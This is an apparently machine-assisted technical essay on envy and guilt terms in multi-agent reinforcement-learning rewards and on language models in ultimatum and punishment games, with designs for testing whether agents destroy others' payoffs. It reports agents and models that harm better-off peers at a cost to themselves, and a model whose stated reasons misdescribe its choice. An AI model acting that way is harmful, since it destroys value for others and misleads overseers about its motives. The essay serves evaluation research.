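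Falk and colleagues tested this in their three-player Prisoner's Dilemma. In one version, a token spent on punishment took 3.33 from a cooperator but only 2.5 from a defector, so a person concerned with the average should have punished the cooperator. Instead, 45 of the 73 people who cooperated punished only defectors, and 5 punished both.

A reward that compares an agent's payoff with the average of the others' payoffs gives the agent an incentive to harm even those that are worse off, though people may not behave this way. Suppose an agent has 4 and its three companions have 10, 10 and 1. The companions' average is 7, and destroying one unit lowers it to 6.67 whether the victim has 10 or 1. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, only a loss to one of the richer two reduces envy, and a loss to the poorest adds guilt. Comparison with the average removes this protection for agents that are already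 worse off. If the poorest agent is also the closest or the least able to fire back, it becomes the best target.

The SVO reward has this flaw because its angle uses the others' average. The shots at high-reward agents are consistent with this because the beam in that game removes most of the target's smoothed reward rather than a fixed amount. In the earlier example, that reward is about three times as large for a high-reward agent. Once scaling makes the two types' rewards comparable, a shot at either lowers the average by about the same amount. Equal time out of the game under the corrected SVO reward may therefore mean only that agents stopped choosing between targets, and firing may still have increased their reward.

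### Estimating others' payoffs from one's own rewards

When agents can't see each other's rewards, Mohamed and colleagues have each agent learn a model of its own reward and apply that model to what it observes others doing. This estimates what the observer would have earned in the others' place, which matches their actual rewards only if all agents value the same events equally.

This can be an advantage when agents differ only in how much they value the same thing. In the unequal Harvest, each agent would value everyone's apples at its own rate, so the false gap between agents that ate equally would disappear without any scaling.

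Mohamed and colleagues tried a similar case in Cleanup, where an apple was worth 2 to two of the five agents and 1 to the other three. With inequity aversion, the poorest agent earned 224 when agents used their own estimates and 117 when they had the true rewards. But even agents with the true rewards didn't respond to the difference in value. The two high-value agents ate about as many apples as the others and ended with about twice the return under every method. So the experiment doesn't show whether such estimates would mislead an agent that does respond to differences in value.

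The formula suggests that agents who value different things could incur envy penalties even when their true payoffs are equal. Suppose one agent gets 2 from an apple and 1 from a pear, while another gets 1 from an apple and 2 from a pear. The first has eaten five pears and the second five apples, so each has earned 5. Judging by its own values, each estimates that the other has earned 10, and so incurs an envy penalty on a gap of 5. Either can reduce its penalty by destroying what the other has. The same disagreement over what counts as equal can arise in negotiation.

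In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) warn about this kind of error in an earlier method, in which an agent imagines swapping places with another and values the result by its own standards. They note that a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall, while a cat would not. They suggest that agents project task-specific or agent-specific rewards only narrowly, and that the other agent be able to signal when it has suffered a large loss. Such a signal would correct an agent that harms others unknowingly, but it wouldn't deter one whose envy penalty falls because of the loss.

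Past rewards can be misleading even when agents value everything alike, as with cleaners in Cleanup. Wei and colleagues avoid this by comparing expected future returns in their own reward. Mohamed and colleagues add to their estimates the observer's forecast of what it would earn from the other agent's position. With a full view of Cleanup, five inequity-averse agents using estimates and forecasts earned 1,353 in total, and the poorest earned 252. With true past rewards instead, the total was 964 and the poorest earned 96.

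When each agent could see only a 15-by-15 window, the agents using forecasts earned nothing. The reward estimates were still accurate, with a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards. The forecasts failed because each agent had to value a part of the map that it had not learned to judge from that position. Adding forecasts to true rewards also reduced earnings from 573 to zero. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that the agents were reacting to gaps that didn't exist.

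## What envy-averse agents do in bargaining

When a deal requires two agents' consent, either one can destroy the other's gain by refusing, so an agent can level down without a fining beam. An envious agent has a reason to refuse that a selfish agent lacks, because without a deal neither side gets ahead of the other. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, uses "bargaining" for any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, including algorithmic trading and litigation.

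### The smallest share a responder accepts

In the ultimatum game, accepting an offered share s below one half leaves the responder 1 − 2s behind the proposer, so its utility is s − α(1 − 2s). Refusing leaves both with nothing, for a utility of 0. The responder therefore accepts only if

$$s \ge \frac{\alpha}{1+2\alpha}$$

The smallest acceptable share is 0.44 at α = 4 and just over 0.45 at α = 5. It approaches one half as α grows but never reaches it. An agent with α = 5 that refuses 45 out of 100 gives up 45 to remove 55 from the proposer, or 0.82 units for each unit the proposer loses.

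Fehr and Schmidt point out that even a small weight of α = 1/3 makes a responder refuse any share below 20 percent. With α = 0.05, the smallest acceptable share is under 5 percent, but it rises to about 30 percent if penalties accumulate over many steps with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95.

In a sequential game, whether an agent accepts an offer also depends on who was ahead beforehand. An agent with a large enough lead accepts any positive share, because the deal raises its payoff and narrows its lead. It may refuse the same offer later, when it has fallen behind.

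Guilt can also block a deal if the effective β is above 1. At β = 0.05 and λ = 0.99, the accumulated weight is about 1.7, so a responder that starts level with the proposer would refuse any share above 71 percent.

### A market in which the winner can withdraw

Competition can prevent envy from affecting the outcome of bargaining. Fehr and Schmidt consider a market in which several proposers each offer a share to one responder, who can accept or refuse only the highest offer. At least two proposers end up offering the whole amount, whatever weights they place on inequity, because a proposer that offers less loses the deal to a rival and still gets less than the responder.

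Fehr and Schmidt then change the rules so that the responder may choose any offer and the chosen proposer may withdraw at the last moment, destroying the whole surplus. Selfish or altruistic proposers would behave as before, but an envious one may withdraw so that everyone gets the same payoff, zero.

Suppose there are n players in total and the chosen proposer has offered s, which is more than half. It is behind the responder by 2s − 1 and ahead of the n − 2 losing proposers by 1 − s. Withdrawing pays when

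$$(1-s)\big[(n-1)-\beta(n-2)\big] < \alpha(2s-1)$$

With α = 5 and β = 0.05, a proposer with one rival withdraws any offer that gives the responder more than 58 percent. With eight rivals, it tolerates up to 73 percent, because the responder is one of nine players it compares itself with.

A responder who foresees this may choose an even split over a better offer that is likely to disappear, which weakens competition among the proposers. Fehr and Schmidt proposed the game as a test of their theory but reported no data on it. They use the same reasoning to suggest that fairness matters more in labor markets than in most markets for goods, since an underpaid worker can reduce effort but a customer has no similar option.

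An agent can look harmless to a designer in a market where it can't cancel deals, but it may start destroying surplus once it can cancel them.

### Two agents that measure fairness differently

The acceptance threshold is always below one half, so two envious agents can always agree on how to split a sum that both value equally. Agreement is not guaranteed when they value it differently.

Suppose two agents with α = 5 must divide 100 units or get nothing. One values each unit at 1 and the other at 2. If the low-value agent gets q units, the payoffs are q and 200 − 2q, which are equal at q = 66.7. Below that point the low-value agent is behind, and its utility is

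$$q - 5(200-3q) = 16q - 1000$$

so it needs at least 62.5 units. Above that point the high-value agent is behind. Its utility is 1200 − 17q, so it concedes at most 70.6 units. Any split between these limits is acceptable to both.

Now suppose the high-value agent compares units and measures its own gain in units too. It considers 50 each fair, and its utility when it gets fewer than 50 is 600 − 11q, so it concedes at most 54.5 units. This is less than the other agent will accept. The table gives all four combinations.

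| Low-value agent compares | High-value agent compares | Low-value agent needs at least | High-value agent concedes at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | Payoffs | 62.5 | 70.6 |
| Units | Units | 45.5 | 54.5 |
| Units | Payoffs | 45.5 | 70.6 |
| Payoffs | Units | 62.5 | 54.5 |

Only the last combination rules out a deal. Each agent uses the measure that favors itself, and together they demand 108 units when only 100 are available. Both end up with nothing, although dividing the units to equalize payoffs would have given each agent a payoff of 66.7.

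Two designers could create this conflict unintentionally. In this example, scaling each payoff to the agent's own range, as Demir and colleagues do, is equivalent to comparing units. An advantaged agent that compares scaled payoffs could therefore fail to agree with a disadvantaged agent that compares raw payoffs.

The agents can reach a deal if α is smaller. With these self-serving measures, the two ranges overlap as long as α is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.4. At the human average of 0.467, both agents would accept any split that gives the low-value agent between 39 and 76 units. If penalties accumulate by a factor of 14.5, however, α has to be below about 0.17 for the ranges to overlap.

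In *Fairness in Ultimatum Games with Asymmetric Information and Asymmetric Payoffs*, Kagel, Kim and Moser (1996) had players bargain over chips that were worth different amounts of money to each side. Proposers generally made offers based on a definition of fairness that favored themselves. Responders were more likely to refuse an unequal split of the money if the proposer had intended it, and the Fehr–Schmidt formula can't capture this difference.

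Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) produced a similar failure with trained agents in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. In their game, two players can collect a shared coin together, but one always benefits more. Some agents learned to maximize the players' total reward. Others maximized the total minus a penalty for inequality, which means sometimes letting the disadvantaged player take a coin of its own. Each agent also learned to punish the other player by minimizing its reward after detecting defection.

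The researchers then paired agents that had trained separately. They scored each pair from 0, for a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best outcome by either standard. Pairs scored 0.82 when both agents used total reward and 0.95 when both used the inequality penalty. Pairs with different standards scored 0.12 when one player had the inequality penalty and 0.92 when the other player did. This difference fits the table, where disagreement is harmless if each agent's standard favors the other agent, although Stastny and colleagues don't explain the two scores this way.

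Their penalty applies to the joint outcome, so it isn't an envy term, and no agent benefited just because the other lost. Some of the damage occurred because agents mistook a different standard of fairness for defection and punished it. Allowing one agent to switch standards raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible. But a flexible agent can end up following whichever standard a stubborn partner prefers.

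### Spite, envy and costly conflict

Macé and colleagues argue that spite makes destructive conflict more likely. Bargainers risk conflict because they are unsure what the other side will accept. A spiteful agent minds conflict less, since it values the other side's losses, and finds winning more rewarding, since the loser ends up with less. They add that spite could keep AI systems that share human values from forming alliances against systems that don't.

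They don't analyze inequity-averse rewards, and their argument only partly applies to envy. Suppose an agent can settle for 45 out of 100 or fight. A fight destroys 20, and the winner takes the remaining 80. The spiteful agent's reward in the table is its own payoff minus 0.83 times the other agent's. An agent with α = 5 puts the same relative weight on the other's payoff while it is behind.

| Agent | Utility of settling | Utility of winning | Utility of losing | Fights if its chance of winning is above |
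|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 45 | 80 | 0 | 56% |
| Spiteful | −1 | 80 | −67 | 45% |
| Inequity-averse (α = 5, β = 0.05) | −5 | 76 | −400 | 83% |

The inequity-averse agent is the least willing to gamble, because losing would put it 80 behind. But it would rather have everything destroyed, for a utility of 0, than accept a settlement with a utility of −5. Envy therefore makes an agent more likely to choose conflicts that ruin both sides equally, such as a refusal or a stalemate, and may make it avoid conflicts that one side wins.

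Macé and colleagues describe four ways training could select for spite. Spite could work as a commitment device if others give in to an agent that seems willing to bear large losses. It could be a direct proxy for reward, as when developers keep only the highest-scoring agent and harming rivals helps an agent come first. An agent could also learn spite from human demonstrations of retaliation, or develop it through faulty generalization, as when a tendency to punish for deterrence grows into disproportionate revenge.

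An inequity-averse reward most resembles the direct proxy, because harming a better-off agent raises the reward immediately, whether or not the victim changes its behavior. The link between harm and reward is even closer than in their example, because the designer has written the benefit of harm into the reward. The commitment route may also contribute if a designer picks a large α because other agents learned to back down during training.

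The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published the argument, continues to research traits such as spitefulness and punitiveness in language models. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* describes a shift from measuring these traits to understanding how they emerge.

### The case for a credible refusal

An agent that accepts any offer will tend to get low ones. Fehr and Schmidt show that a proposer with β below 0.5 who knows the responder's α will offer the smallest share the responder will accept. A responder with α = 0 gets nothing, while one with α = 5 gets 45 percent and never has to refuse. Envy therefore raises the responder's extrinsic reward without destroying anyone's payoff. This is the strongest reason to want some envy in a bargaining agent, and like the punishment of free riders, it relies on a credible threat.

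The benefit depends on the proposer knowing α. Suppose a selfish proposer knows only the mix of weights that Fehr and Schmidt assumed for people. If the proposer offers a third, 90 percent of responders accept and the proposer earns 0.60 on average. Everyone would accept 44 percent, but the proposer would then earn only 0.56. The proposer therefore offers a third, and the 10 percent of responders with α = 4 refuse and get nothing, while those with α = 1 accept and get a third.

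A responder's past behavior can reveal its preferences. *Information Bargaining* (2025) cites an evolutionary model from 2000 in which fair offers evolve if proposers can learn which deals a responder has accepted before. A proposer that repeatedly meets the same responder could use refusals to work out the lowest offer it will accept, but each refusal means a lost deal.

Macé and colleagues accept that an AI system may get worse offers if others see it as less spiteful. They expect this effect to be small, because other agents may not know what determines the system's preferences or may have already committed to a strategy. This reasoning also weakens the case for envy, because a high α doesn't deter agents who can't detect it.

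Credible commitments can also backfire when both sides make them. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource. Envy leads to less extreme demands if both agents use the same measure, since two agents with α = 5 demand only 45.5 percent each. If each agent uses a self-serving measure, as in the example with 100 units, their demands can be just as incompatible.

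### Language models as bargainers

Language models often bargain without having been given an envy term, so their refusals need a different explanation. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve small and medium-sized open-weight models on a fixed set of ultimatum offers, from 10 to 50 out of 100. Three had an acceptance threshold of 25 or 33, which would correspond to an α of about 0.5 or 1. One accepted every offer. Two refused nearly every offer in a set that included even splits, which no value of α can explain.

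Bin Tareaf then changed the game so that refusing paid the responder 40. Only the one model trained for reasoning adjusted fully to the new payoffs, refusing nearly all offers up to 37 and accepting those of 40 or more. Two others raised their thresholds but didn't match the new payoffs exactly. Another had no threshold in the ordinary game but began refusing offers of 30 or less in this one, close to the usual human limit. Bin Tareaf attributes this to memorized experimental results. A refusal that looks envious may therefore come from a model's training text.

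Fitting the formula to a model can also give a misleading result. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates an α of 0.454 and a β of 0.542 for Google's Gemma, and reports that the model accepts any positive offer. But an agent with that α would refuse offers below 24 percent. Agents can also refuse offers without being envious. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models accepted most offers, while Bayesian agents that maximized their own surplus often refused.

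Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence of destructive choices in *neuralFOMO*, where they had eight models choose how many points they and a peer would get. Llama-4-Maverick moved to options that hurt the peer more, even when it lost points by doing so. In one set of options, a model could give up 2 of its own points to take 3 from the peer, by choosing 2 for itself and −2 for the peer over 4 and 1. An envious agent would do this only if it were still behind afterward and had an α above 2. If it were already ahead, the choice would require spite. The prompts described a competitive evaluation and told the models whether they were leading or lagging, so the results may not carry over to ordinary tasks.

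Bin Tareaf's results also cast doubt on punishment as a deterrent among these models. In a public-goods game, agents could give up 1 point to remove 3 from another agent. This option lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, and contributions fell most in the models that used the most points on punishment.

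## Testing a trained agent for leveling down

An agent may shoot in Harvest or refuse an offer for several reasons, so watching it play its usual game rarely shows whether it levels down. A tester can learn more from small games in which different motives lead to different choices. The tester first lets the agent destroy another agent's payoff when doing so can't bring it any extrinsic reward, then varies who is ahead, how much reward the agent gives up to destroy the payoff, and what else it could do. Except for the named studies, the designs and arithmetic apply the Fehr–Schmidt formula and have no published results.

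### A button that only destroys

Hughes and colleagues built three games in which two agents sit in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button. Agents earn reward only by collecting apples, and an episode ends when no apples are left.

| Game | Apples at the start | Effect of the button | Agents that pressed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take apples | Twice as many in the left room | The right agent removes every apple the left agent hasn't yet collected | Envy-averse |
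| Give apples | Twice as many in the left room | The left agent adds apples to the right room and keeps its own | Guilt-averse |
| Dictate apples | All in the left room | The left agent sends all its uncollected apples to the right room | Guilt-averse |

Selfish agents didn't press any of the three buttons. "Take apples" isolates leveling down because the left agent can't change how many apples the right agent gets. The right agent therefore can't gain by deterring or teaching the left agent, and the left agent can't retaliate.

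These games can detect an envy or guilt weight but give little information about its size. In Take and Give, the agent loses no apples by pressing, so an agent that is behind gains by taking if α is above zero, and one that is ahead gains by giving if β is above zero. Pressing reduces the agent's own apples only in Dictate. In a one-shot game, an agent gains by giving an apple away only if β is above 0.5. If Hughes and colleagues used their usual β of 0.05, the agents probably pressed because the penalty accumulates over many steps, which makes 0.05 act like 0.73 when γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95.

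Two changes would make Take apples a better test. Episodes should have a fixed length, because in the original a press can also end the episode early and so spare the agent further envy penalties. The button should also remove one apple at a time. Suppose the right agent's room holds 10 apples, the other room holds 20, and both agents eat at the same speed. If the right agent presses the original button at once, it ends up 10 ahead. If it eats its own 10 before pressing, both end with 10. An agent with a guilt term does best to wait, but a spiteful agent or one with envy alone has no reason to. With single-apple presses, a tester can see whether the agent stops when the two are level.

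Training new agents from scratch in this game tests the reward formula, but judging a finished agent requires testing its policy. A network that has never encountered a button can't have learned what it does, so the agent needs practice, during which it keeps learning from its original reward. If it presses the button before it has had time to learn the effect, the press can only be an accident or a habit.

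### Assigning the advantage at random

The tester should choose at random which agent is richer in each episode, so that the richer agent has done nothing wrong and the tested agent plays both roles. In some episodes, both agents should get the same number of apples. Pairing the tested agent with a new, unrecognizable partner each time removes any reason to build a reputation.

Published punishment games often leave out this control. In a game from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), a model and its partner start with 100 points each. The model gives 50, which is doubled to 100 for the partner, and the partner gives nothing back. The model now has 50 points and the partner has 200, and the model can give up 6 of its points to remove 30 of the partner's. Anger at the partner would explain choosing to do so, but so would any α above 0.25. A tester could separate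 the two explanations by assigning the 50 and 200 points at random and then offering the same choice.

*Outraged AI* (2025) describes a game that combines the two motives in another way. One player divides 30 points with a second, and an observer with 10 points can pay to reduce the divider's payoff to zero. The observer usually has fewer points than the divider, so punishment isn't necessarily outrage on the second player's behalf. If the observer punishes fair dividers as well, outrage can't be the reason. Even after a split of 15 each, an observer with α = 1 and no guilt would gain by paying up to about 1.7 points to reduce the divider's payoff to zero.

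The payoffs in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), an experiment with people, would be useful for a button test. Each token a participant spent removed 5 from another person's bonus of 100, and nobody received what was lost. The targets had used a language model to look up an estimate, and the experimenters chose them because they might seem undeserving. A test for leveling down would keep the payoffs and choose the targets by lottery.

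### Finding the price at which the agent stops

Next, each press should also reduce the agent's own payoff. In a two-player game, an inequity-averse agent stops pressing when the payoff it gives up per unit destroyed reaches α/(1 + α). If the tester finds that the agent stops at c, the weight is c/(1 − c). This is the effective weight, after penalties have built up over the episode. To compare it with the α in the reward formula, the tester must divide it by the accumulation factor, which is 14.5 in the example above.

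| Agent stops at a price of | Effective α | α in the reward formula, if the factor is 14.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.008 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.017 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.28 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 1.3 |
| 0.986 | 73 | 5 |

Large weights are hard to measure this way because weights from 1.3 to 5 all correspond to prices between 0.95 and 0.986. Each press must also be small enough to leave the target ahead. Otherwise the guilt term affects the choice, and the stopping price no longer depends on α alone.

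The tester should include some prices above 1. No envy weight can justify paying them if the reward compares raw payoffs, because the agent would lose more than its target and fall further behind. A spiteful agent that subtracts 1.5 times the other's payoff from its own would pay up to 1.5. (Scaling payoffs to each agent's range, as Demir and colleagues do, can push the limit for envy above 1 as well.)

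The agent needs practice at each level of penalty for pressing. If it learned to press when there was no penalty, it may keep pressing for some time after the penalty rises, and the penalty at which it stops would then partly reflect how slowly it learns.

### Offering a way to earn

An agent that destroys when it has nothing else to do may not destroy when it can earn. The last change is to let the agent choose at each step between collecting e for itself and removing D from the better-off agent, with no penalty for either. It must not collect from the other agent's supply.

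Earning raises the agent's utility by (1 + α)e and destroying raises it by αD, so destruction is the better choice only when

$$\frac{D}{e} > \frac{1+\alpha}{\alpha}$$

If an inequity-averse agent can either earn some amount or destroy the same amount of another agent's payoff, it should earn, however large α is. With an effective α of 1, it should switch to destroying once it can destroy more than twice as much as it can earn. With an effective α of 73, being able to destroy 2 percent more than it can earn is enough.

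This gives a second estimate of the same weight, which should agree with the first. For example, an agent that stopped paying at a price of 0.5 has an effective α of 1 and should switch when D is twice e. If the agent destroys even when the amounts are equal, the formula doesn't describe its behavior, and the tester should suspect spite, habit or incomplete learning.

The log should record every choice, not just whether the agent destroyed anything. An agent that collects apples whenever it can and destroys other agents' payoffs only when no apples are left needs a different remedy from one that ignores available apples to destroy payoffs.

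### Telling envy from other causes

The pattern across all of these conditions is more informative than any one result.

| Cause | When behind | When level or ahead | At a price above 1 | When earning is as fast as destroying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy term | Destroys | Doesn't destroy | Stops | Earns |
| Narrow spite | Destroys | Destroys | Continues if the spite is strong enough | Destroys if the spite is strong enough |
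| Clumsy exploration | Presses occasionally | Presses as often | Presses as often | Chooses at random now and then |
| Habit from another game | Destroys if a familiar cue is present | The same | Continues until it unlearns the habit | Depends on the cue |

Exploration alone can cause a lot of destruction. Suppose an agent takes a random action in one step out of ten, and pressing the button is one of ten possible actions. It will press by accident in 1 percent of steps, and 63 percent of 100-step episodes will contain at least one accidental press. With the original Take button, a single press can wipe out the other agent's apples. The tester should turn exploration off or, if the algorithm requires it, compare the agent's rate of pressing with that of selfish agents trained in the same way.

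Deterrence is harder to rule out in an agent trained in Harvest, which may have learned to fire because its neighbors then ate less and more apples grew back. Firing has no such benefit in the button game, but the agent may keep doing it because of that training. A tester can return the agent to Harvest with two scripted neighbors, one that eats quickly in a dense patch and one that slowly eats the last apples in sparse patches. An agent that fires out of envy should target the fast eater, while one that fires to protect the apples should target the slow eater.

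If the scripted neighbors never react to fines, deterrence also stops working. With further training, an agent that fired only to change its neighbors' behavior should stop firing. An agent with an envy term should keep firing, because each hit on a better-off neighbor still reduces its penalty.

The agents of Hughes and colleagues see everyone's smoothed rewards at each step, so a tester can also swap the displayed rewards of two neighbors while leaving the game unchanged. If the agent's shots move to the neighbor that now appears richer, it is responding to the reward gap. If it keeps shooting the same neighbor, it is using some other cue, such as position or apple density. The tester must freeze the policy first, because an agent that keeps learning would adapt to the false display.

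### What to count in the original game

A tester can use the small games to learn why an agent destroys other agents' payoffs, but needs the logs of the full game to measure how much damage it does. The tester should count the resources agents gather separately from their returns after fines, as Hughes and colleagues did for Harvest.

The log should also contain a table of who hit whom, with the gap between the two agents before and after each hit. Without this table, a tester has to infer the targets from indirect evidence, as Demir and colleagues did. Raw counts can still mislead if one type of agent is nearby more often, so the tester should divide the hits on each type by the number of steps in which a shooter could have hit it.

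Evaluations should report the worst-off agent's return alongside the total for every training run. An average across runs can hide a single disastrous one, as the Harvest results of Mohamed and colleagues suggest.

Selfish agents are an essential comparison, because they can benefit from destruction too. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained selfish agents in a version of Harvest in which the beam removes its target for 25 steps. At first the agents found no use for the beam and stopped firing. After about 900 episodes they harvested so well that they depleted the apples. From about episode 1,500 they began to fire at each other over the few remaining apples, and then also fired when apples were more plentiful.

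The total harvest rose again during this fighting and slightly passed its original level, because fewer agents were eating at any one time. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents used the apples much less sustainably. In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could fire. It learned to drive the others from a territory and harvested more than they did. A rise in firing is therefore not evidence of envy. A tester who stopped at episode 900 would also have concluded that these agents were peaceful.

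### Equality and peace

Perolat and colleagues also introduced measures of group outcomes that later work often reports. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient. If agent i's return for the episode is $R_i$ and the group's total return is $S$, then

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i<j}|R_i - R_j|}{N S}$$

The numerator adds up the gaps in return between all pairs of agents, and the denominator scales that sum by the group's total return. When no return is negative, E is 1 if all agents earn the same and 1/N if one agent earns everything.

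Because of the scaling, equality doesn't change when every return shrinks by the same factor. As a hypothetical example, two groups play Harvest with the original fining beam. In the second group, each of the five agents hits others twice and is hit twice, which lowers its return by 102.

| | Group without fines | Group with fines |
|---|---|---|
| Apples gathered | 900 | 600 |
| Hits | 0 | 10 |
| Returns after fines | 200, 200, 200, 200, 100 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 10 |
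| Total return | 900 | 90 |
| Equality | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The group with fines gathers two-thirds as many apples but keeps only a tenth as much reward, and its equality score is identical.

The measure fails when returns are negative, which is common with a 50-point fine. If two agents end with −50 each, E is 1. If they end with 0 and −100, the total is the same, but the negative denominator makes E 1.5, so the unequal pair scores higher than the equal one. A small positive total can push E far below zero. For example, returns of 51 and −50 give −49.5. If the total is exactly zero, E is undefined.

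A tester should therefore not report this measure for any run that contains a negative return. The average gap between pairs of agents, not divided by the total, still works with negative returns. It is 40 and 4 for the two groups in the table, so it too can make a poor group look better. A tester should report it alongside the total and the worst-off agent's return.

Peace is the average number of agents in play at each step. If 10 agents play for 1,000 steps and the beam removes agents 40 times, for 25 steps each, the agents miss 1,000 of their combined 10,000 steps, and the peace score is 9. The score doesn't depend on which agents were removed, so 40 removals of one rich agent count the same as four removals of each agent.

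The Peace score is also useless for the fining beam, which takes reward from the target without removing the target from the game. The score stays at its maximum even if agents fine each other hundreds of times. For that beam, the tester needs the number of hits and the total reward lost to them.

### Estimates for language models

A tester can describe payoffs directly to a language model and ask it to choose, but the simplest experiments reveal little about envy. For example, an equal split in a dictator game is evidence of guilt (β above 0.5) but gives no information about envy (α).

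Offers in ultimatum games are also poor evidence. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, found that some models made very generous offers because of the risk of refusal. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, found that only five of ten models offered more when the other player could refuse. Gu, in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, repeated the ultimatum experiment with five consumer models and found offers between 30 and 47 percent. To estimate α, a tester needs the model's decisions as a responder.

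Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) estimated both weights for GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They ran 50 sessions of 18 scenarios, drawn from a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, a trust game and an ultimatum game, each played with six sets of payoffs. The prompts followed the instructions for an earlier human experiment and asked for the model's choices in both roles and its beliefs about the other player. The estimates were α = 0.035 and β = 0.61, compared with 0.16 and 0.24 for people.

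That low α is misleading in the case most relevant to leveling down. In the ultimatum game, a refusal left both players with 10 points. GPT-4o accepted an offer of 20 out of 100 points in 96 percent of sessions, but accepted 15 in only 54 percent. People accepted 15 in 81 percent. Refusing 15 gives up 5 points to remove 75 from the proposer, which an agent with any α above 0.07 prefers. GPT-4o therefore destroyed the proposer's payoff more often than people did when doing so required giving up the fewest points, although its estimated α is less than a quarter of theirs.

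Lu and colleagues warn that the weights summarize behavior and may not correspond to anything inside the model. GPT-4o barely adjusted to payoffs in most scenarios, so a fixed rule of cooperating fits its behavior about as well as guilt. The results were similar when Lu and colleagues used the exact human instructions or raised the value of a point from $0.50 to $5,000. But two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated, except by accepting offers in the ultimatum game, so estimates for one model can't stand in for another, even from the same developer.

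*AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, a later summary of the same research by Chen, Hansen and Lu, reports α = 0.18 and β = 0.67 for GPT-4o. The guilt weight (β) is close to the earlier estimate, but the envy weight (α) is about five times as large. Under the earlier envy weight, the model would give up at most 0.03 units of its own payoff to destroy one unit of another agent's. Under the later one, it would give up as much as 0.15.

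| Source | Model | α (envy) | β (guilt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 0.035 | 0.61 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* | Gemma-7B | 0.454 | 0.542 |

Gemma's α probably comes from the size of the totals. The experimenters used totals of 2 to 10 and whole-number offers, repeated each case 100 times, and took the lowest offer the model usually accepted as its threshold. Gemma accepted almost any positive offer, so its threshold was close to 1. A threshold of 1 gives α = 0.125 for a total of 10 but α = 1 for a total of 3. A model with no envy would get the same estimates, because the only offer below 1 is 0. Larger totals and finer offers would avoid the problem.

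Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested three newer open-weight models in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They gave each model 15 simple choice tasks and three repeated dilemmas, with 500 scenarios per dilemma, and allowed for short-sighted planning and random errors when fitting its preferences. Without a persona in the prompt, all three models had an inequality weight near zero in both the choice tasks and the dilemmas.

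This result is reassuring, but Abels and colleagues used one weight for the size of the gap, whichever side was ahead. If a model's choices tend to avoid being behind and favor being ahead, the two effects could cancel out in that single weight. Estimating α and β separately would reveal this.

Abels and colleagues also found that behavior in the simple tasks didn't reliably predict behavior in the dilemmas. The models gave the partner's payoff about as much weight as their own in the tasks, but almost none in the dilemmas. A model that doesn't press the button in a one-shot test may therefore still destroy payoffs in a longer game.

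Instructions can create the preference. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight in the dilemmas was 0.98 when the models were told, through a persona, to care only about reducing inequality, and −0.99 when they were told to seek inequality. A tester therefore has to use the agent's deployment system prompt and retest the agent if that prompt changes.

### Wording and motives in language-model tests

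Even neutral changes of wording can affect how much a model gives away. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) gave eight models the dictator game in ten equivalent wordings, ten times each, and varied the system prompt, amount and currency. The DeepSeek and Claude models stayed close to an equal split throughout. Gemini, Grok and, to some extent, Mixtral were erratic, and Gemini gave away far more when the prompt said "BTC" than when it said "Bitcoin". Some models often gave away more than half, which the formula can't explain unless α is negative.

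The order of the options can also matter. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve models on investment choices. The models ranked the options fairly consistently, but the strength of their preferences changed with an option's position and with the addition of a clearly worse alternative. These changes affected choices only when a model was nearly indifferent. This is a particular problem for measuring envy because the stopping price is the point at which the agent is indifferent. A tester should shuffle the options and report the range of stopping prices across wordings.

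In the closest published test of destruction, Ramamoorthy and colleagues use a points game to score how far each choice reduces a peer's points. In one version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 always took 4 points and left the peer with 2, although they could have had 5 and given the peer 7. An inequity-averse model would do this only if its α exceeded its β by more than 0.5, but a model that just tries to outscore its peer would also do it. Claude justified its choice partly by pointing out that both sides gained, although both would have gained more from the other option, so a model's explanation is weak evidence of its motive.

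Retaliation is a possible cause in this game too. A Qwen model gave up 4 points to hurt its peer, but only after learning that the peer had made an aggressive choice. Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave models questionnaires about envy. GPT-5-mini rated its own envy highest, at 6.3 to 6.7 out of 7, but Llama-4-Maverick was the destructive model in the points game.

To run the button test on a language model, a tester could tell it that a computer has drawn the payoffs at random, that nobody receives what is destroyed and that the players won't meet again. The tester should also present the same choice as a plain list of allocations, without words such as "remove" or "punish", because a model may have learned to refuse anything described as harm but still pick the allocation that leaves the other player with less.

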